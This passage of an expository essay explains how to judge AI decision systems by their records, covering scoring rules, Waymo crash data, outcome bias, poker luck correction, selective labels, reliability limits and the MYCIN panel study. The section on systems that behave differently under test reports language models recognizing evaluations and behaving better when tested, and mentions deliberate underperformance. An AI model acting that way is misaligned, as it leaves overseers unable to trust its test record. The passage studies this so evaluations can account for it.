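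The eight losses in 1966 are more informative, because it usually takes fewer cases to refute a grand claim than to establish one. A program with a 31% chance of avoiding defeat in each game would lose all eight about 5% of the time (0.69<sup>8</sup>), so the true chance for Samuel's program was probably below 31%. Championship-level players avoid defeat far more often against one another. When Schaeffer's program Chinook played the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws, with four wins for Tinsley and two for Chinook. Eight games were enough to reject the claim that Samuel's program belonged at that level, but 39 games were too few to show whether Tinsley or Chinook was stronger.

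### When some errors cost more than others

Counting correct decisions gives every error the same weight, which people seldom want. Here are three ways of deciding which of the 1,000 emergency patients are urgent, again with invented figures.

| | Urgent patients missed | False alarms | Decisions right | Total cost if a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious program | 5 | 95 | 90% | 195 |
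| Relaxed program | 25 | 25 | 95% | 525 |
| Calling nobody urgent | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |

The cautious program makes twice as many errors as the relaxed one, but it misses 20 fewer urgent patients and raises 70 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital only needs to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 3.5, rather than on an exact figure, and most people would find that easy for urgent patients.

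Moor's betting example has a similar problem, because picking winners is only a proxy for making money. Suppose two bettors each place 1,000 bets of $1. The first backs 350 winners, which return an average of $2.60, including the stake. He gets back $910 and loses 9% of his money. The second backs 150 winners, at an average return of $7.50. She gets back $1,125 and gains 12.5%. Counting correct picks puts the first bettor far ahead, even though he loses money.

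Counting money takes longer to give a reliable answer when a few large wins decide the total. If every winner paid the average, the 95% interval for the second bettor's result after 1,000 bets would run from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 29%, so she may have no edge. She would need about 1,800 bets with the same results before the interval excluded breaking even. The first bettor's interval already excludes it, running from a loss of about 17% to a loss of about 1%.

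So the assessor can say with some confidence that the first bettor loses money and that the second does better, but can't yet say that she is a good bettor. Counting only winners would have given a narrower interval, but for the wrong quantity.

### Scoring probabilities

Many computers give a probability instead of a yes or no, such as a 90% chance that a borrower will repay a loan. Marking such a forecast as right or wrong loses information, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. It also counts expected failures as errors, since one in ten loans with a 90% forecast should fail.

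The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a program gives a 90% chance of repayment to one borrower, who repays, and 60% to another, who defaults, its scores are (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36, which average 0.185. A forecaster who said 50% for both would average 0.25, and one who was certain that both would repay would average 0.5. The program and the certain forecaster both favored repayment each time and were wrong once, but the program scored better because it gave the borrower who defaulted a 60% chance of repaying instead of 100%.

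The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster thinks that an event has probability q but reports p, the score she should expect is:

q(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup> = (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. If her belief is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. If the score were the plain difference instead of its square, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so exaggerating would improve her score.

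The second term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. Someone who correctly says 2% every day in a desert where it rains on 2% of days will average a score of about 0.02. An equally good forecaster with no other information, in a place where it rains on half of days, will average 0.25. Comparing an AI forecaster with a human one therefore means little unless both answer the same questions. They should also answer on the same day, because a forecaster who answers a week later may have read another week of news.

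The Brier score is poor at separating good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 is wrong by a factor of 100, but their expected score is only about 0.0001 worse than that of a forecaster who gives the true chance. Where such differences matter, the assessor can use a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

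### Fifty million miles without a driver

In 1979, Moor could only imagine computers that drive cars and cause far fewer deaths, injuries and damage than human drivers do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since built up a long enough record to test parts of this idea.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*), Waymo's own researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They built the benchmarks from the miles people drove in each state and the crashes police recorded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction Waymo's researchers found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

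An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It leaves out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time. Some of its results follow, with rates per million miles. A ratio below 1 means Waymo's cars crashed less often.

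| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The uncertainty in that figure comes almost entirely from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human rate is based on about 900,000. Waymo's 50 million miles included only three crashes with cyclists, so its true rate for those crashes could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, so its true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the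 human rate to almost four times as high.

The most delicate choice was what to count as a crash. Federal rules made companies report even trivial contacts, but about half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They couldn't judge blind because every report in the database concerned an automated vehicle.

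Their data contain 372 crashes on public roads involving a driverless Waymo car. They judged that 25 of these would have been reported to the police and 39 might have been, and they counted both groups. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate, while counting all 372 would make it 83% higher. Both figures are far outside the published interval, which accounts for chance variation but not for uncertainty in these judgments.

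Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo, since it would compare all of its crashes, however minor, with only those human crashes that someone reported. Whether 64 is about right is harder to judge. To check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in all the companies' reports. They found it in 16% of the crashes they had classed as not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. They take this as a sign that their count is on the high side. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes in the full sample, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable or possibly reportable. At the same percentages, about 83 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes would have involved the police, which would raise the ratio from 0.32 to about 0.41, still a large advantage over human drivers.

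The baseline also raises some doubts. Waymo drove in a different mix of cities from the human drivers, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there still gives a reduction of about 67%. The mix of roads is harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to adjust for this. The human rate also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive. The average is probably the right comparison for deciding whether to let the cars replace ordinary traffic, but it is less suitable for choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver.

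Injuries need to be assessed separately because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars to injure, rather than from better driving.

Deaths were the most serious harm in Moor's example, but the record is too short to judge them by. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but at the human rate it would have had only about one. By the rule of three, its true rate could still have been up to about 2.7 times the human one. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with the same confidence, that the cars' fatal crash rate was no higher than people's.

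Waymo has since driven much further. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The figure counts crashes, not injuries as the headline says. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance, so a rough comparison of deaths is becoming possible. In figures available by March 2026, Waymo also reported 85% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, a reduction of 39 crashes. This category is narrower than all crashes with cyclists, and the analysis is the company's own, but it rests on many more events than the three in the earlier data.

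None of this applies automatically to other companies. Most of them don't publish the miles their cars drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares what share of crashes are of each type. This method works for every company that files reports, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

Moor also supposed that accidents soared whenever people overrode the computer in his imaginary cars. In that case, he argued, there would be good reason not to let people override it. Waymo's record can't yet be used to test this part of the example. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in which Waymo's system was driving under human supervision, but the company publishes its miles only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

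## When a good record cannot be trusted

Moor allowed that justifications can matter even under a clear standard if the record "for some reason is not trusted", but he did not say what might make a record untrustworthy. Even a record that covers many decisions and has a fair baseline can mislead if chance produced the results, nobody saw some of the outcomes, or the tested cases differ from future ones. An assessor can sometimes repair the record, but otherwise must rely partly on other evidence, such as justifications or an inspection of the system.

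### Good decisions with bad results

Chance can make a bad decision turn out well, or the reverse. Luck largely averages out over thousands of decisions, and the intervals in the previous section allow for it. It misleads assessors more when they have only a few striking results, because people find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) measured this effect in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although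 they knew everything relevant that the physician had known.

Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their own ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher. The experiment was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 people and found the effect again.

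In another experiment, students predicted how competent each physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that hospital staff carried out the operations, so the physician's surgical skill could not affect the result. A good outcome still raised the predictions by an average of 3.4 points, even after the researchers excluded students who thought the outcome was relevant. The effect was small, but it came from a single result that contained no information about the physician.

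In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the known deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but after a red card there is a good argument for staying. The classmate who drew two black cards had therefore decided better than the one who drew two red cards. Yet after two red cards, 13 of the 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. After two black cards, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

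Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are often useful evidence. If we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is a clue that something went wrong, and we can learn about the odds from a run of similar results. It is a mistake to give a result weight once we have all the information the decision maker had. When a decision turns out badly, they recommend reviewing it from the decision maker's point of view at the time. An assessor can also hide the results from whoever reviews the individual decisions.

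### Removing the luck from poker

In poker, researchers can remove much of the luck from the record. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player poker against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that players also use as a unit). Professionals consider that margin huge, but according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

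The AIVAT method adjusts the score of each hand for luck. Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of helping the program. The scorer estimates that the program will win 80 chips on average if a helpful card comes and lose 20 if it doesn't. Before the card is dealt, the program's expected gain is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = 5 chips. A helpful card raises this by 75, so the scorer subtracts 75 chips from the final result. Any other card lowers it by 25, so the scorer adds 25.

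These corrections average 0.25 × (−75) + 0.75 × 25 = 0, so over many hands they neither help nor harm the program. If the estimates of 80 and −20 are badly wrong, the corrections remove less of the luck but still average zero, because the average depends only on the odds of the card, which the rules of the game fix.

Good poker players vary their play at random, for example by bluffing only some of the time. If the program's strategy is available, AIVAT also corrects for these random choices, in the same way as for the cards. In addition, it averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely each was. This works because opponents can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had held different cards and made the same bets.

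Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation of the result per hand from 26.0 chips to 21.3, and the full method reduced it to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many hands as the uncorrected results would.

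If Claudico's results varied as much as those in the simulation, where a big blind was two chips, the 95% interval for a loss of 9 big blinds per 100 hands would be about 0 to 18. With AIVAT, the interval around the same estimate would be about 6 to 12. AIVAT can also reverse the impression given by the raw result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, note that the program Pluribus lost chips overall in its main experiment against professionals, but AIVAT showed it to be superhuman.

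Few decisions outside games come with exact odds. A hospital can't copy this method directly, because nobody can say how likely a particular patient was to get worse overnight. But testing a program and a doctor on the same patients also removes some of the luck.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those approved, or 5%, default. An assessor then has a computer judge the same applications.

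| | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer would approve** | 500 people, 25 defaulted | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| **Computer would refuse** | 100 people, 5 defaulted | 300 people, outcome unknown |

The computer would also approve 600 people, including 100 whom the lender refused. Its default rate could be anywhere from 25 in 600 (about 4%), if all 100 would have repaid, to 125 in 600 (about 21%), if all 100 would have defaulted. Collecting more applications of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because the share of unknown outcomes would stay the same.

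The computer's approved borrowers defaulted at a rate of 5%, just like the lender's, but that figure leaves out the 100 people whom only the computer would approve, whose outcomes are unknown. The 100 people whom only the computer would refuse also defaulted at a rate of 5%, so they were no riskier than average. The computer therefore matches the lender only if no more than five of the 100 unknown cases would default. The number may well be higher, since the lender refused those people, probably for a reason.

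D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the computer's decisions when they were stricter than the loan officers', but not when they were more lenient.

Using approved applicants with similar files to fill in the missing outcomes fails if the loan officers reacted to something not in the file, such as an evasive answer in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range if the human decision maker sees more than the data record contains. To get a single figure, its method has to assume that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of a recorded outcome.

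*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in bail decisions. Judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and only released defendants have a chance to commit a crime in the meantime. The researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

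Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The assessor starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and has the computer pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released. If the computer's 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the computer chose better, and the assessor has not had to guess any outcomes. But the comparison tests only how well the computer chooses additional people to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed.

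Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a wider use of their algorithm and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they depend on estimates of what some jailed defendants would have done if released.

Experiments can also help. D'Amour discusses a method for trials that randomly determine whether a human decision maker sees the computer's advice. On average, both groups of cases contain the same share of people who would default or reoffend. If decision makers release fewer of these people in one group, they must have detained more, so the assessor can calculate the difference between the groups without seeing every outcome. For a computer acting alone, the trial still gives only a range, though usually a narrower one.

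The most direct remedy is to approve some of the disputed applicants at random and see whether they repay. A lender may find this worth the cost of a few bad loans. Random approval is much harder to justify when a wrong decision could kill someone.

### Leaked, selected and outdated cases

A record can also overstate a system's competence because information about the test cases influenced the system or the scoring. Kim and Sandholm showed how much this can inflate a record by deliberately misusing the luck correction for poker. The correction requires estimates of how good each position is, and they tuned those estimates on the same Pluribus hands they were scoring.

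When Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates to make the results as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players regard a twentieth of that as immense. The result was also impossible, because players can only win what others lose. Kim and Sandholm then tuned the estimates to favour whichever conclusion they wanted, and got overwhelming statistical evidence from the same hands both that Pluribus was a losing player and that it was a winning one.

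The corrections average to zero only if the scorer chooses the estimates before seeing the cards. Kim and Sandholm therefore advise choosing the estimates before looking at the evaluation data. They stress that the original verdict on Pluribus was correct, so their experiment is a warning about the method, not evidence of cheating.

With language models, the leak usually happens in training, when the text they learn from includes the questions and answers of a published test. A model can then score well by recalling answers. One sign is a score that drops when someone changes the names and numbers in the questions or writes new questions of the same kind. The new questions may also be harder, so the assessor should give both sets to people who have seen neither. The best protection is to write the questions after the model's training ends and keep them private.

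Selection can inflate a record even without a leak. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each one on a different random set of 100 cases. The best score will typically be about 78%. If the developer reports only that score, an outsider can't tell that it was the best of 20. The assessor should ask how many versions and runs there were, then test the chosen version again on new cases.

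Even an accurate record goes out of date. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For instance, the insurance institute's study of Waymo left out freeways, so it doesn't show how the cars drive on them.

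An assessor can look for changes that make a good record unreliable by breaking the record down by date and comparing its mix of cases with the current one. After a software update, the assessor needs a fixed set of old cases to check whether the new version has lost any abilities, and recent cases to check whether it handles current conditions.

### Right answers on a wrong basis

In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the plan was to treat low-risk patients without admitting them to hospital. The most accurate program was a neural network, which stores what it learns as numbers that people can't easily interpret. It did well on test data, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

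Their reason came from a less accurate program that had learned readable rules from the same data. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. This treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern.

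The test record did not expose the problem because the test patients had received the same kind of care, so "low risk" was the right answer for those with asthma. But the hospital would have used the prediction to decide who got treatment, and sending patients with asthma home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The researchers needed to know how many of these patients would die at home, another outcome nobody had seen. Testing ten times as many patients who had received that care would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

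A record of patients with asthma who stayed at home would have revealed the problem, but Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Inspection was therefore necessary in practice.

Inspection can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test for, but someone with the right knowledge still has to notice that the pattern is wrong. A doctor would be more likely than a programmer to question the asthma rule. Caruana also warned that, even with the asthma problem fixed, the neural network might have learned other bad patterns that the readable rules had missed.

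His own approach was to use models that people can read. One type, the generalized additive model, adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, so a doctor can look at the effect of age or asthma on its own. If the system is a neural network or a language model, an assessor can change one fact and see what happens to the output. Removing asthma from a patient's file, for example, should not raise the predicted risk. But this only tests for problems the assessor already suspects. Asking a language model for its reasons is easier, but the reasons it gives may not be what led to its decision.

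### Systems that behave differently under test

A record also misleads if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. A system doesn't need to be intelligent to do this. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. The cars had passed, but the results were useless as evidence of their emissions on the road.

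A language model can recognize a test and behave differently without anyone programming it to. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial or was probably a test. Some models also behaved better when they showed signs of recognizing a test, though the size of the effect varied between models and kinds of test. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it.

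A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters more for some tests than for others. Recognizing a mathematics test does not help a model solve the problems, so a high score is still good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because a model could do worse on purpose. The problem is greatest for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user or ignore a restriction, because a model may only need to recognize the test to pass it.

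Suppose a model breaks a rule in 14 of 1,000 test cases, a rate of 1.4%. It broke the rule in none of the 300 cases where it wrote that it was probably being tested, so all 14 violations came from the other 700, a rate of 2%. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, 2% is the better estimate for ordinary use. The true rate could be higher, because the model may have recognized some of the 700 tests without saying so. But the 300 cases may have been more blatant temptations, which the model would have resisted even without suspecting a test. To find out, the assessor could rewrite those cases to look more natural and run them again.

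Realistic tests reduce the problem, and the most realistic cases come from actual use. An assessor can replay past requests or, with suitable permission, check a random sample of what the model does after release. If the model behaves clearly worse in use than in the tests, the assessor should give the test record little weight. Training a model not to mention tests is a poor remedy because it may hide the problem without fixing it.

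### Failures too rare to have a record

For some systems, even one failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They cite an estimate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what an assessor can conclude from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If the failure rate is constant and the assessor starts with no opinion about it, then after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is:

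t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

An assessor who starts out more confident will finish more confident, but then most of that confidence doesn't come from the test. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, they must essentially believe it before the test begins.

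Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers corrected faults during testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier test results no longer apply to the program.

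The remaining confidence has to come from a safety case, which is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini examined the kinds of evidence a safety case might contain and found weaknesses in all of them.

A good record with similar products gives far too little assurance when one failure would be a catastrophe. If a development method has produced eight successful systems out of eight, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the ninth will succeed is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. That leaves a 10% chance of failure, and the calculation assumes that the ninth system resembles the other eight.

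Good separate records for a system and its backup don't show how rarely both will fail together. The cases that defeat the first system are often hard for the backup as well, even if separate teams built the two systems. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and its backup once in 1,000, both would fail together once in 10 million uses if their failures were independent. But if the backup fails in one in ten of the cases that defeat the first system, the joint rate is one in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher.

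A mathematical proof can be much stronger than any test because it can cover every input. Proofs of software have become far easier to produce since 1993, but one of Littlewood and Strigini's objections still holds. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that a braking program always responds correctly to its sensor would not cover an iced-over sensor if the description left out ice.

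A safety case has to include the claimed failure rate, the conditions under which the claim holds, and evidence for whatever confidence the assessor had before testing. It also has to explain how the different pieces of evidence combine. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people usually did this last step informally and unconvincingly. They calculated that a good development history followed by a long test without failures supports more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

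If the argument falls short, the people responsible can give the system a job in which its failures do less damage, or one that requires much less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as an example of the second. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and an assessor could collect data from enough operations to find out whether it did.

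## Using expert panels when the right answer is disputed

To build a record, someone has to say which decisions were right. When qualified people disagree about that, an assessor can ask a panel of experts to judge the computer's decisions alongside people's decisions on the same cases. The panel's verdicts are opinions, so the assessor also has to know how much its members agree.

### Ten patients and eight specialists

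*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of this kind on MYCIN, Moor's example of a program that decides under fuzzy standards. The results of an earlier evaluation, on blood infections, were hard to interpret because the specialists knew what they were judging and disagreed about the best treatment. The new test was therefore blind. It covered meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and the task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the microbe.

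A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Someone who knew the program might have unintentionally chosen cases that suited it. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on a written summary of each case. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. All eight could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. The tenth set of prescriptions was what the hospital's own doctors had given the patients. Including a student was a good idea because it also tested the panel. If the panel had rated the student as highly as the faculty, its ratings would have been useless as a measure of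 skill.

The panel consisted of eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis. For each case, they first wrote their own recommendation, which committed them to a view, and then rated the ten prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and nobody told the panel that one prescriber was a computer. Specialists could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The "acceptable alternative" rating let them approve a choice they would not have made themselves. Without it, the test would mostly have measured how often MYCIN's choices matched each specialist's habits.

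Eight specialists rating ten prescriptions for each of ten patients produced 800 ratings, or 80 per prescriber.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases a majority accepted (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
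| Hospital's doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The same panel accepted 55.5% of the faculty's prescriptions on average, and three of the five faculty members would have qualified for the panel themselves. Without this comparison, the computer's 65% would look mediocre.

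### Why 80 ratings are not 80 trials

MYCIN came first, ahead of the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. If the ratings were independent, and MYCIN and that faculty member were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in four.

The evidence is weaker still because the ratings are not independent. All eight specialists who rated MYCIN's treatment of a patient were rating the same prescription, so one unpopular choice could produce up to eight unfavorable ratings. MYCIN did not get majority approval in three cases. In each, it prescribed penicillin and at least half the panel preferred a combination of two drugs, so all three results may come from a single prescribing tendency.

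A standard formula gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information:

n<sub>eff</sub> = 80 / (1 + 7ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two specialists' ratings of the same prescription, and 7 is the number of other specialists who rated it. If ρ is 0, all 80 ratings count in full. If ρ is 1, the specialists always agree, and the 80 ratings are equivalent to only ten independent ones. Yu and colleagues don't report ρ, but a value of 0.3 would make the 80 ratings equivalent to about 26 independent ones. The 95% interval for MYCIN's 65% would then run from about 46% to 80%, instead of 54% to 75%.

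Even with 26 ratings, the 35-point gap between MYCIN and the student would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the student's low score alone may have produced that result. The test used each specialist's total over the ten patients, so it allows for the choice of specialists but not the choice of patients.

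The study is decent evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for difficult meningitis cases about as well as Stanford's specialists, but no evidence that it chose better. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation, and explain that rating 100 prescriptions already took the panel a lot of time. The study could have covered more cases without adding to that work if each specialist had rated ten cases from a pool of 40, with two specialists per case. At the same ρ, the 80 ratings would have been equivalent to about 62 independent ones. However, the prescribers would have had to treat four times as many cases, and two opinions per case reveal less about disagreement than eight.

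### A clear criterion beside the panel

Once the cause of an infection was known, the researchers could also check whether each prescription would have worked against it. This standard is much clearer, and the last column of the table shows the results. MYCIN, three faculty members and the hospital's doctors had no failures. The others had seven, five of which involved a case of tuberculous meningitis.

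People rank differently on the two criteria. Faculty 1, whom the panel rated highest of all the people, missed a treatable microbe, while Faculty 5, the lowest-rated specialist, missed none.

Part of the reason is that the clear criterion does not penalize overprescribing. The hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. A doctor who gave every patient several broad-spectrum drugs could get a perfect score. The criterion also does not cover microbes that were likely but turned out to be absent, so a doctor who forgot about tuberculosis would be marked down only if the patient had it. Ten cases without a failure are also too few to show that failures are rare.

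Other studies of MYCIN gave figures of 75% and 90.9%, but these percentages can't be used to rank its performance across studies or to show that it was worse at meningitis. Differences in cases and counting are large enough to explain the spread. The same ten meningitis prescriptions scored 65% by individual ratings, 70% by majority vote and 100% by whether the drugs covered the microbe. Counting majorities can raise a figure a lot. If each of eight specialists independently accepts 75% of a program's prescriptions, at least five of the eight will accept about 89% of them. The choice of cases also affects the result. Yu and colleagues chose hard cases and expected that routine ones would have produced more agreement.

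### How disagreement limits a score

Many tests of AI systems instead treat the panel majority's answer as correct and count how often the system matches it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement within the panel limits how high even an expert can score on such tests.

Their model treats the expert as a biased coin. If three in five specialists typically hold the majority view, another specialist with similar training should side with the majority with probability p = 0.6. Over N independent cases, the specialist's expected score is p, and the chance of matching the majority at least r times is:

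P(at least r) = Σ<sub>k=r…N</sub> (N choose k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>N−k</sup>

With p = 0.6, an expert's expected score on 100 cases is 60, and the chance of scoring 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. With p = 0.9, that chance is over 99%. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin scores 50% on average in both cases. The expert's average lead over the coin is therefore 40 points when specialists mostly agree but only 10 points when they are nearly evenly split, and the smaller lead makes it much harder to tell a good system from a useless one.

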